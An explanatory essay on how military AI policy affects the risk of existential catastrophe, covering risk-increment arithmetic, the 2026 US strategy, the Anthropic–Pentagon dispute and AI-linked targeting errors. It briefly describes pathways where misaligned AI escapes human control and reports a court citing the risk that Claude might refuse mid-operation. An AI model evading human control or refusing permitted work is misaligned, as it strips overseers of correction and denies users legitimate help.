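# How military AI policy changes the probability of existential catastrophe

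## What it means for a policy to change the risk

Military AI policy is the body of orders, laws and contracts through which a government decides where its armed forces may use artificial intelligence, how much testing comes first and which decisions stay with people. It mainly covers decision-support systems, which are software that analyses information and recommends actions to a human commander, and autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Governments are now bringing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, into military use. According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), AI tools helped to synthesise intelligence, rank targets and build strike packages in Iran, and operations in Ukraine, Gaza and Venezuela have also used AI.

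People disagree about how military AI affects the chance of human extinction. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) warns that decision-support systems can fail, meet conditions they cannot handle or be hacked, and that their spread makes miscalculation between adversaries more likely. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that the technology industry is too busy with imaginary doomsdays to attend to a real danger of one, which he says arose between nuclear powers. The Common Dreams opinion piece *No World Leader Wants to Push the Nuclear Button* links Pentagon contracts with AI companies to the extinction warning that the heads of those companies signed in 2023.

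Others think that falling behind is the greater danger. In January 2026 the US Department of War (2026), as the present administration calls the Defense Department, told its senior leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (A misaligned AI system pursues goals other than those its developers or users intend.) Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, draws the same lesson from Ukraine, where he says drone warfare caught the United States "flat-footed" (Hindustan Times, *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*). When a researcher left the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone, Michael dismissed the warning as a "doom loop", according to The Next Web's *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026).

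*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI companies and safety organisations have used a purported arms race and speculative existential risks to skew how much risk is considered acceptable. As a result, it argues, military AI has advanced faster and under weaker safety thresholds.

Hardly anyone in this dispute says how much a military policy adds to the risk. Most of the numbers people cite are values of p(doom), an informal name for a person's subjective probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains that some people mean extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who has offered such a figure himself, calls these numbers wild guesses. Even a well-founded p(doom) would not show how much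 a military policy adds, because it covers AI as a whole, including civilian laboratories, and does not compare that policy with an alternative. Someone whose p(doom) is 20% can consistently attribute less risk to armed forces than someone whose p(doom) is 1%.

### Extinction, catastrophe and large wars

An existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, as Toby Ord defines it in *The Precipice* (2020). Ord's wording shortens that of Nick Bostrom, who introduced the idea in 2002 and defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen adopt Ord's definition in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) and note that it includes unrecoverable collapse, stagnation and dystopia as well as extinction.

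Permanence is the hardest condition to meet in Ord's definition. A disaster that killed most people alive would not count if the survivors eventually recovered and resumed scientific and technological progress. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) describes a much wider category, global catastrophe, as serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, such as a pathogen that kills hundreds of millions. A war that killed 10% of humanity, some 800 million people, would clearly qualify as a global catastrophe, yet more than seven billion people would survive. The Second World War killed far fewer, about 75 million people or roughly 3% of the world's population, and a war would have to kill some thirty times that share to cause extinction.

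Most research on military AI is about early events that could lead to catastrophe, such as a wrong target, a false alarm or a worsening crisis. Evidence that a system makes war more likely therefore doesn't establish how much it changes the risk of extinction. That also depends on the probability that a war would cause extinction, which may be small.

A country that loses its technological lead, or even a war, has suffered a national disaster, but humanity may well survive it. Falling behind a rival therefore adds to existential risk only if weakness might invite a war that ends in catastrophe, or if the rival's victory might be permanent. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe a version of the second possibility. Some people in Western countries fear that an authoritarian rival with superior AI would build a technological dystopia, and certain forms of that dystopia would count as existential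 catastrophes, however likely or unlikely they are. Clarke and Whittlestone similarly discuss features of the world that become "locked in" for an extremely long time.

### The policy and its alternative

A policy's effect on risk depends on what the government would have done instead. A world with no military AI is a poor comparison because few people in this debate propose it. Three other alternatives are closer to what people are proposing.

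One kind of policy slows adoption by requiring testing. The armed forces would keep the same uses but field a system only after it had met set standards. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a version of this in which the US defence department still adopts systems quickly, but they should perform consistently, stay strictly within their intended use and show no erratic behaviour under operational conditions. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls for writing safeguards into the US defence policy bill for fiscal year 2027.

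Another alternative is to adopt military AI everywhere except in nuclear decisions. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping moved some way towards this in November 2026, when they agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, counted the agreement among the major achievements of Trump's trip. The agreement is broader than keeping AI out of nuclear decisions, because it covers every military decision, but it is also weaker, because it requires only that a human take part. AI could still prepare the warning and the recommendation on which that human acts. Neither government put the agreement in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

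The last policy is to keep frontier AI out of weapons. The military could still use general-purpose models for analysis, logistics and planning, but not to select or attack targets. OpenAI's contracts include a partial version of this policy. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that principles OpenAI published in July 2026 bar the military from using the company's technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". But a company can restrict the use of only its own models, and the Hindustan Times names Google's models and Elon Musk's Grok among the others on the department's networks.

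How much a policy changes the risk depends on the alternative it is compared with. Comparing full adoption with adoption that excludes nuclear decisions isolates the effect of AI on nuclear decisions, because errors in conventional targeting occur in both cases and cancel out. If the alternative is slower adoption, the difference is the risk from faults that testing would have caught, minus any added risk from being weaker than rivals in the meantime. The alternative also includes how other countries behave, so a ban that rivals copy is a different alternative from an identically worded ban that they exploit.

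### The risk increment

The risk increment is the probability of catastrophe under a policy minus its probability under the stated alternative, over the same period:

increment = P(catastrophe given policy) − P(catastrophe given alternative)

"Given" has a causal sense in this formula. Governments are more inclined to rush weapons into service when they expect a war, so a world with fast military adoption may be more dangerous for reasons other than the adoption itself. The two probabilities must therefore start from the same situation and differ only in what the government does next. The increment can be negative, for example if rapid adoption deters attacks and this lowers the risk by more than the accidents it causes raise it.

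Nobody can observe either probability, and no past extinction of humanity exists from which to calculate a rate. The usual way round this is to divide the problem into pathways. A pathway is one causal chain from a policy to catastrophe, with a probability at each link. In its simplest form it needs three inputs. The baseline, *b*, is the probability of some dangerous event, such as a nuclear war, under the alternative policy over a stated period. The relative increase, *r*, is the amount by which the policy raises that probability, as a share of the baseline. The remaining input, *e*, is the chance that the event, once it happens, becomes existential. For small risks,

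increment ≈ sum over pathways of *b* × *r* × *e*

Under the alternative, a pathway contributes *b* × *e* to the total risk. Under the policy it contributes *b* × (1 + *r*) × *e*, so the policy changes the risk by *b* × *r* × *e*. Adding the pathways together is an approximation, because more than one of the dangerous events could occur, but the error is negligible when the risks are small. For example, two independent risks of 1% combine to 1.99% rather than 2%. The assumption that *e* stays fixed matters more. If AI made a nuclear war larger as well as more likely, *e* would rise along with *b*, and the formula would understate the increase in risk.

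Percentages cause much of the confusion in this subject, because a relative change and a change in percentage points can sound alike. If an event has a baseline probability of 5% and a policy raises it by a relative 10%, the new probability is 5.5%, an increase of 0.5 percentage points. If one in fifty such events became existential catastrophes, the policy would add 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.0001 to the probability of existential catastrophe, which is 0.01 percentage points, or one chance in 10,000. (These inputs are arbitrary and only illustrate the arithmetic.) It would be true to say that the policy raises this existential risk by 10%, but a reader who took that to mean ten percentage points would overstate the increase a thousandfold.

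Time needs similar care. If an event has the same probability *h* in each year, independently of other years, the chance of getting through *T* years without it is (1 − *h*)^*T*, and the chance that it happens at least once is

1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

An annual risk of 1% compounds to 39.5% over fifty years, whereas simple addition would give 50%. If a policy raises the annual risk by a tenth, to 1.1%, the fifty-year risk rises to 42.5%. That is a relative increase of only about 7.5%, so an analyst cannot assume that the risk over a long period rises by the same proportion as the annual risk. The effect also depends on how long the policy lasts. If the government reversed it after five years and the annual risk returned to 1%, the fifty-year risk would be 39.8%, barely above the baseline.

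### Direct causes and risk factors

Some dangers, such as an engineered pandemic, could cause an existential catastrophe by themselves. Others, which Ord calls existential risk factors, make one more likely or reduce humanity's ability to respond to it. War between great powers is the common example. Such a war might not destroy civilisation, but it could push the countries involved to use nuclear or biological weapons, or to fund the invention of worse ones.

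Ord estimates the size of this factor by asking how much of the existential risk of the next hundred years would disappear if people knew that the great powers would not go to war with each other in that time. His answer is about a tenth. Since he puts the total risk at about one in six, the threat of great-power war accounts for roughly 1.7 percentage points, more than he assigns to most of the specific hazards he examines. This is a risk increment measured against a century without great-power war, and Ord offers it as a personal estimate that cannot be precise. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* gives a guess of 0.05% to 2% for something narrower, the chance of an existential catastrophe *directly* due to war in the next century.

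Military AI is mostly a risk factor in this sense. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen trace how AI that already exists, or has a clear path to deployment, could add to older dangers. In one of their chains, competition over AI between two nuclear states becomes military and raises the probability of a nuclear first strike; the war causes a nuclear winter, then famine, then possibly extinction. In another, an AI arms race leads developers to take less care over safety, and this continues until someone builds a system powerful enough for misalignment to be catastrophic. Their position paper shows that these chains are coherent, but it doesn't estimate the probability of any link, and it deliberately leaves out the benefits of AI. The change in risk is a net quantity, so it has to include those benefits. Clarke and Whittlestone list a few, including better translation between countries and mechanisms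 that reward states for sharing truthful information.

Clarke and Whittlestone find it hard to tell a plausible story in which lethal autonomous weapons directly cause a global catastrophe, though they expect the spread of such weapons to raise the risk of one. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) works through six hypothetical scenarios in which AI makes a nuclear catastrophe more likely. Such scenarios show that AI could contribute to a catastrophe but provide little evidence of how likely that is. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, who expects deadly AI mistakes to recur, told VOA in November 2026 that concrete scenarios of AI errors starting or escalating a war were still lacking.

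The main candidate for a direct cause of existential catastrophe is an AI system that humans can no longer stop and that has access to weapons or other means of mass harm. People disagree about whether such a system could kill everyone. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher cited by The Next Web, takes cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knows of no realistic scenario for killing all humans.

The sum over pathways includes a risk factor only through the baselines of the pathways it affects. Great-power war, for example, is part of the baselines for both nuclear war and an engineered pandemic. Listing it as a separate pathway alongside nuclear war would count the same catastrophe twice.

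A military AI policy could lead to existential catastrophe by several pathways. A system can pick a wrong target or raise a false alarm, and its operators may let the error through because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. AI advice and machine speed can cause inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict intensifies through acts not meant to intensify it. States can also use AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, people, procedures and links through which a state receives warning of a nuclear attack and orders and controls its own nuclear weapons. AI can threaten a rival's second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, and so give the rival a reason to strike first. Misalignment in systems that run armed forces could lead to loss of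 control, in which humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems that matter. Rival states may respond to a policy by rushing their own systems into service, which would make the other pathways more likely, or by becoming more cautious, which would make them less likely. Several of these pathways involve nuclear war, so the total risk depends heavily on the chance that such a war would end in extinction.

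## What current military AI policies allow and require

### The strategy of January 2026

The main statement of American policy on military AI is a six-page strategy memorandum that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth sent to his senior commanders and officials on 9 January 2026. In it, Hegseth calls military AI a race and tells the armed forces to become "AI-first".

Hegseth sets up seven "pace-setting projects". Swarm Forge brings elite units and technology companies together to try out new ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". (A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it.) Ender's Foundry builds simulations. Open Arsenal is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years",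 and Project Grant is meant to replace static deterrence with "dynamic pressure", which he does not explain. GenAI.mil gives commercial models to the department's three million staff, and Enterprise Agents automates office work. Agent Network matters most for catastrophic risk because it brings general-purpose AI into the steps that lead to an attack. Hegseth does not specify which of those steps a person must still take.

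Each project had six months to show a first version to its users, and has a single leader who reports progress every month. Each service and command had 30 days to name at least three more projects that would follow the same approach. Hegseth also wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models.

That 30-day deadline limits how long testers have to evaluate each new model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), engineers cannot update Claude, Anthropic's AI model, the way they update ordinary software. Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one, and the department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it for operations. Good test results for one model therefore don't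 guarantee good results for its successor.

Hegseth wants to eliminate "blockers" in data sharing, testing and certification, contracting and hiring. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and may waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. Hegseth asks the department to measure how quickly systems reach their users, how much people use them and how they affect missions, but not to count errors.

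The sentence about "imperfect alignment" is in a passage headed "Speed Wins". Hegseth does not define alignment. If he means it in the technical sense, he is telling officials to accept some misalignment for speed. That reading is likely but not certain, because the word can also mean agreement between offices, and the surrounding lines are about learning speed and adoption rates. He does not estimate either of the two risks he compares. His comparison may be right for some uses and wrong for others, since a fault in a model that drafts supply orders would usually do far less harm than a fault in one that helps run an air campaign.

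Later orders also favored speed. Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported in June that the president was directing the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster. For weapons that shoot down drones, Hegseth told commanders in September to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, set a ten-day target for legal reviews and allowed interim approvals where tests point to low or manageable risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. He left the rules on operational use unchanged.

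Two days later he created Project Agincourt to prepare a separate command for autonomous warfare by 1 October 2027. The command is still only a proposal, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The president can establish it, but its commander would need Senate confirmation, and the budget powers Hegseth wants it to have may require a new law. Without waiting for the command, the Army's acting secretary ordered faster fielding of autonomous artillery and other fires, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems on 1 October, with a target of fiscal year 2028. Project Agincourt's leaders have since set their own deadlines, Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

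### Rules on autonomy and testing

The US Defense Department issued its rules on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012, before the race for frontier AI, and reissued them in January 2023. The directive allows autonomous weapons and does not require a person to approve each attack. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and what is appropriate varies with the weapon and the situation. Developers must verify the software and test the weapon under realistic conditions. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including those that defend a base or ship against incoming attacks under an operator's supervision, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for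 urgent military need.

People still disagree about what the rules cover. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) wrote in July that no one could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and argued for updating the department's definitions. Hegseth's strategy may weaken the directive, though it neither mentions nor revises it. Hegseth told the department's AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy. The Barrier Removal Board also appears able to waive the directive's reviews, because the directive is departmental policy and not a statute.

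The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined how projects treat the department's guidelines on "responsible AI". The guidelines, set out in a 2021 memo, include oversight, verification and real-time monitoring but lack the force of a formal instruction. The GAO surveyed one official from each of ten projects, out of more than 300, including systems that identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said their project's requirements did not match the guidelines, three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, and six had identified risks in operational use.

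Ten projects are too few to give a rate for the whole department, and some were at an early stage. Careful teams should identify risks, so the six are not necessarily the worst cases. The three who did not know about monitoring are more worrying, because some faults appear only in operation and, without monitoring, may go unnoticed until they do harm. The division that helps teach the guidelines had permission to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February 2026, and the GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest.

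### What the armed forces already use

By May 2026 more than 1.3 million people in the department had used GenAI.mil, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* (2026). Some of them use it for staff work. A Pentagon official told the newspaper that one Army corps had used generative AI to prepare a set of operations orders in about six weeks, which usually takes nine to twelve months.

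The military also uses large language models in targeting. The department launched Project Maven in 2017 to apply machine learning to intelligence analysis, and Palantir built its current software, the Maven Smart System. During the war in Iran, the military combined Maven with Claude to sift classified satellite and surveillance data as it came in. The Washington Examiner, relaying *The Washington Post*, reports that the two systems suggested hundreds of targets with precise locations and sped up the campaign. Because "hundreds" is a total rather than a daily rate, it does not show how much faster targeting became. It also does not show how many of the suggestions were right or how long anyone spent checking them.

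Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones. That description fits a system that suggests targets and leaves the attack to a person. But Directive 3000.09 does not define such a system as an autonomous weapon, so senior officials do not have to approve it twice, however much the person relies on its suggestions. The strictest American review therefore does not apply to the use of AI that has spread fastest in wartime. Human approval reduces errors only if the person has enough time and information to reject a bad suggestion.

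### The dispute with Anthropic

The sharpest conflict over military AI policy also involved Claude, which Anthropic had supplied to American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of War allowed analysing foreign intelligence and conducting offensive cyber operations, but always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. These exclusions existed only in the contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms.

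In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". In his January strategy, Hegseth then ordered similar language to be added to all the department's contracts for AI services within 180 days. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake might be. He also argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to act lawfully would protect Americans less than it seems to.

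The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February 2026 that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement" (quoted by the radio station WFMD). The department objected to a company having a say in military operations. Emil Michael, its technology chief, complained that Anthropic wanted an approval role, because the company's leaders had said at a meeting that the department would have to call them for an exception to a limit. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, similarly argues that a vendor of critical AI creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses. The worry is reasonable, since permission that depends on a phone call could come too late in combat. If both sides meant what they said, neither wanted Claude to run fully autonomous weapons at the time, and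 they disagreed about who would decide when that changed.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred companies that work for the military from doing any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two statutes.

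Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In California, Judge Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising official policy, and that the company did not meet the first statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. She also found the government's behaviour hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. A day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

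The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the second statute on 25 September by a 2–1 vote. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority considered the risk that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation sufficient under this statute, even without a hostile motive. The government had evidence that Claude had once refused to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version rather than the one for national security users. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version after deployment by the time of the ruling. The majority relied partly on the company's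 control over training and its ability, in theory, to supply updates.

The California injunction blocks the wider ban for now, but the department can still exclude Anthropic's products from its own contracts (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

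OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei called that deal's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, which The Information published. In May the Pentagon announced that OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft and others would provide services on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". OpenAI's principles of July 2026 nonetheless rule out directing autonomous weapons, which overlaps with one of the restrictions the Pentagon would not accept from Anthropic. Because Directive 3000.09 permits some autonomous weapons, a use could be lawful and still break OpenAI's principles.

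### China and the talks at the United Nations

Concern about China is part of the American case for speed. The Washington Examiner cites a *New York Times* report that the autonomous drones in a Chinese military parade alarmed the Pentagon, which concluded that it was behind. A parade is weak evidence, because it doesn't show how many drones the armed forces have bought or how well the software works in combat.

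China has sounded more restrictive than the United States in diplomacy. Since 2018 it has supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. But it defines these weapons narrowly. Its 2022 working paper for the UN talks lists the features of an unacceptable weapon, including that no human controls it at any point in its task and that nobody can stop it once it has started. Few commanders would want such a weapon. China could therefore support the ban and still buy most kinds of autonomous weapon, including many that would need senior approval under the American directive.

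UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. A group of government experts did three years of preparatory work and, according to a United Nations transcript, adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Brazil, Austria and five other countries then proposed negotiating a binding treaty, but the conference in Geneva ended on 21 November without agreement to do so. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters, reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, while about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays *The Guardian*, attributes the collapse to Russian objections during an all-night session.

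The countries settled on a weaker mandate that gives experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that, a month earlier, 163 states in a General Assembly committee had backed negotiations. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people. Estimates of the risk from a military AI policy over the next two years should not assume that a binding treaty from these talks will limit either that policy or its alternative.

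### Five policy settings that change the risk

Two governments that both call their armed forces "AI-first" could add very different amounts of risk, depending on how fast they field systems, how much testing they require, how much autonomy they allow, how close AI comes to nuclear systems and what limits vendors set.

Faster fielding puts more systems into use before anyone has learned from the failures of earlier ones. It also tends to give many units the same new model at about the same time, so one fault can appear in many places at once. The American target of fielding new models within 30 days of public release is close to the fast end of the range. But speed may lower the risk if it deters rivals from attacking.

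A government can move quickly and still test carefully if it pays for enough testers and test ranges. Testing lowers the relative increase, *r*, to the extent that it finds faults that would otherwise have caused a dangerous event. The January strategy keeps testing but lets a board waive requirements that have no basis in statute, so the amount of testing could vary considerably between projects.

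Military AI systems range in autonomy from software that ranks intelligence reports for an analyst to fully autonomous weapons, and greater autonomy gives people fewer chances to stop an error. Risk also depends on the scale of the task. An autonomous drone that can attack one vehicle is less likely to start a war than an agent that plans strikes for a whole campaign, even if a person approves the agent's plan.

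AI can affect nuclear systems without controlling any weapon. It might process data from early-warning sensors, or choose conventional targets that turn out to include a rival's nuclear command posts. A pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear use rules out neither. The unclassified text of Hegseth's strategy does not mention nuclear weapons, though the strategy also has a classified annex. The use of AI around nuclear systems has a large effect on the total probability of existential catastrophe across pathways, because an error in an early-warning centre is more likely to contribute to a nuclear war than the same error in a supply depot.

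Vendors can restrict what the armed forces do with their models, either by contract or by training a model to refuse certain requests. The government's main argument against such limits is that a refusal in the middle of an operation could endanger soldiers. A contractual limit avoids that problem but depends on the customer's compliance, which the vendor may be unable to check. Anthropic, for example, could not see what the department asked Claude to do. When Anthropic kept its two exclusions, the department turned to other suppliers, so a contractual limit lowers the risk of existential catastrophe much less if competitors offer similar models without it.

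## Errors in military AI and the people who rely on it

A mistake by an AI system does no physical harm until a person or another machine acts on it. Before then, an analyst may notice that the output is wrong, a commander may ask for the evidence, or the crew sent to attack may see that the target is not what they expected. A military AI policy that favors speed can change both how many errors occur and how likely these people are to stop them.

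### From a faulty input to a use of force

Many errors begin with an input unlike the system's training data. Daniel Simpson, a US Air Force general, described an example in 2021. An experimental program had learned to recognise a missile in images taken at an angle, and the Air Force then gave it images of several missiles taken from almost directly overhead. Simpson estimated that the program was right about 25% of the time, according to Fudzilla, which cites Defense One. The program's confidence rating was about 90%, so an operator relying on that rating would have had no warning.

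Engineers call such a system brittle. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, traced the problem in a 2020 report to training data with too many images from one vantage point and too few from others. A driverless-car company can send out more cars to collect the missing data, but armed forces often can't collect the images they lack. They may have plenty of satellite and drone images of an enemy's equipment but few from other angles. Testing under realistic conditions is the main check at this step. The 30-day deadline leaves less time for testing, but it also gets corrected models to users sooner.

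Large language models can also go wrong on ordinary inputs. They produce fluent text whether or not the evidence supports it, and a plausible but false statement in that text is called a hallucination. A user can catch hallucinations by checking each claim against its source, but that takes up much of the time the model was supposed to save. If the user accepts a false claim, a commander, a lawyer or the crew at the scene may still reject it.

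A rough formula shows how these steps combine. Let *N* be the number of AI outputs in a year that could prompt a use of force, *p* the share that are wrong, *m* the chance that the user misses an error, and *c* the chance that everyone after the user misses it too. Then

wrongful uses of force per year ≈ *N* × *p* × *m* × *c*

Suppose *N* is 1,000, *p* is 2%, *m* is 20% and *c* is 5%. The result is 0.2 wrongful uses of force a year, or one every five years. Now suppose the military adopts a model that makes errors half as often, uses it ten times as much, and hurries its staff so that they miss 40% of errors instead of 20%. The result rises to two a year. These numbers are invented, but they show that a more accurate model can lead to more wrongful uses of force if people use it more and check it less.

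### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026 an error got past nearly all of these checks. That September, CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed that an intelligence report had circulated across the US military during the war with Iran. According to the intelligence report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

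An analyst at Special Operations Command had written the report with a chatbot, using information from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which retells CNN's account, describes a system that combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says instead that the analyst brought the classified and open material together and gave both to the chatbot. This difference affects how to prevent a repeat, because an analyst who chose the material could have checked the answer against it, but a system that searches databases by itself may draw on records the analyst never saw.

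The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. This added no evidence, but it made the earlier error harder to notice, because officers who might have doubted a chatbot's answer were used to trusting reports in that format.

Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely, learned that AI had helped produce it and found that the chatbot had misidentified the material. They called the operation off, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). None of the published accounts explains why officials looked more closely. If a review was required, similar errors would probably get the same review, but if one officer happened to be suspicious, the next error might get through.

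Much of the story is unconfirmed. It rests on anonymous sources, four of whom described the preparations to intercept the ship. The Pentagon and the Pacific branch did not answer CNN's questions. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, and did not say where the ship was going. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* adds that nobody has disclosed which checks the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation, or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong.

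The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion. Biddle goes further and argues that the incident could have led to human extinction. That would have required the boarding to go ahead, China to respond with force, and the fighting to become a nuclear war that nobody survived. An earlier case suggests that a forceful response from China was far from certain. In November 2025, American special forces boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean and seized cargo bound from China to Iran (Faucon and Seligman, 2025, *U.S. Forces Raid Ship, Seize Cargo Headed to Iran from China*), and no war with China followed. But China might have reacted more strongly to the boarding planned in 2026, which would have targeted a Chinese ship rather than just cargo from China.

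A closer precedent is the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship that the United States accused in 1993 of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited in the Gulf for weeks until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but neither side used force. American intelligence had made a similar mistake without AI, so the 2026 error cannot count entirely as risk added by AI. But the *Yinhe* dispute was public and left time for diplomacy and an agreed inspection, whereas in 2026 armed troops were about to board.

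It is also unclear how much the January 2026 strategy contributed. The analyst might have used a chatbot even under a slower policy. But officials told CNN that different parts of the military use different tools under inconsistent instructions, and that no single set of rules governs how staff must verify AI-generated information before an operation. Veteran intelligence officials added that AI increases the pressure on analysts to publish quickly, and that younger analysts may trust it too readily. One source said other hallucinations had occurred. No one can calculate an error rate from this case without knowing how many such errors there were and how many reports analysts wrote correctly with AI.

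### Checks under time pressure

The ship moved slowly enough for officials to change their minds, but the crews of Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq and Kuwait in 2003 had much less time. A battery tracks objects by radar, classifies them by how they fly and can launch missiles automatically or on an operator's command. On 23 March one battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the battery received no reply when it queried the aircraft's identification equipment.

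Britain's Ministry of Defence found in its 2004 inquiry that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Training had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked on the Pentagon's autonomy policy, explains in *Army of None* (2018) that the operators had ordered the launchers readied but had not meant to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

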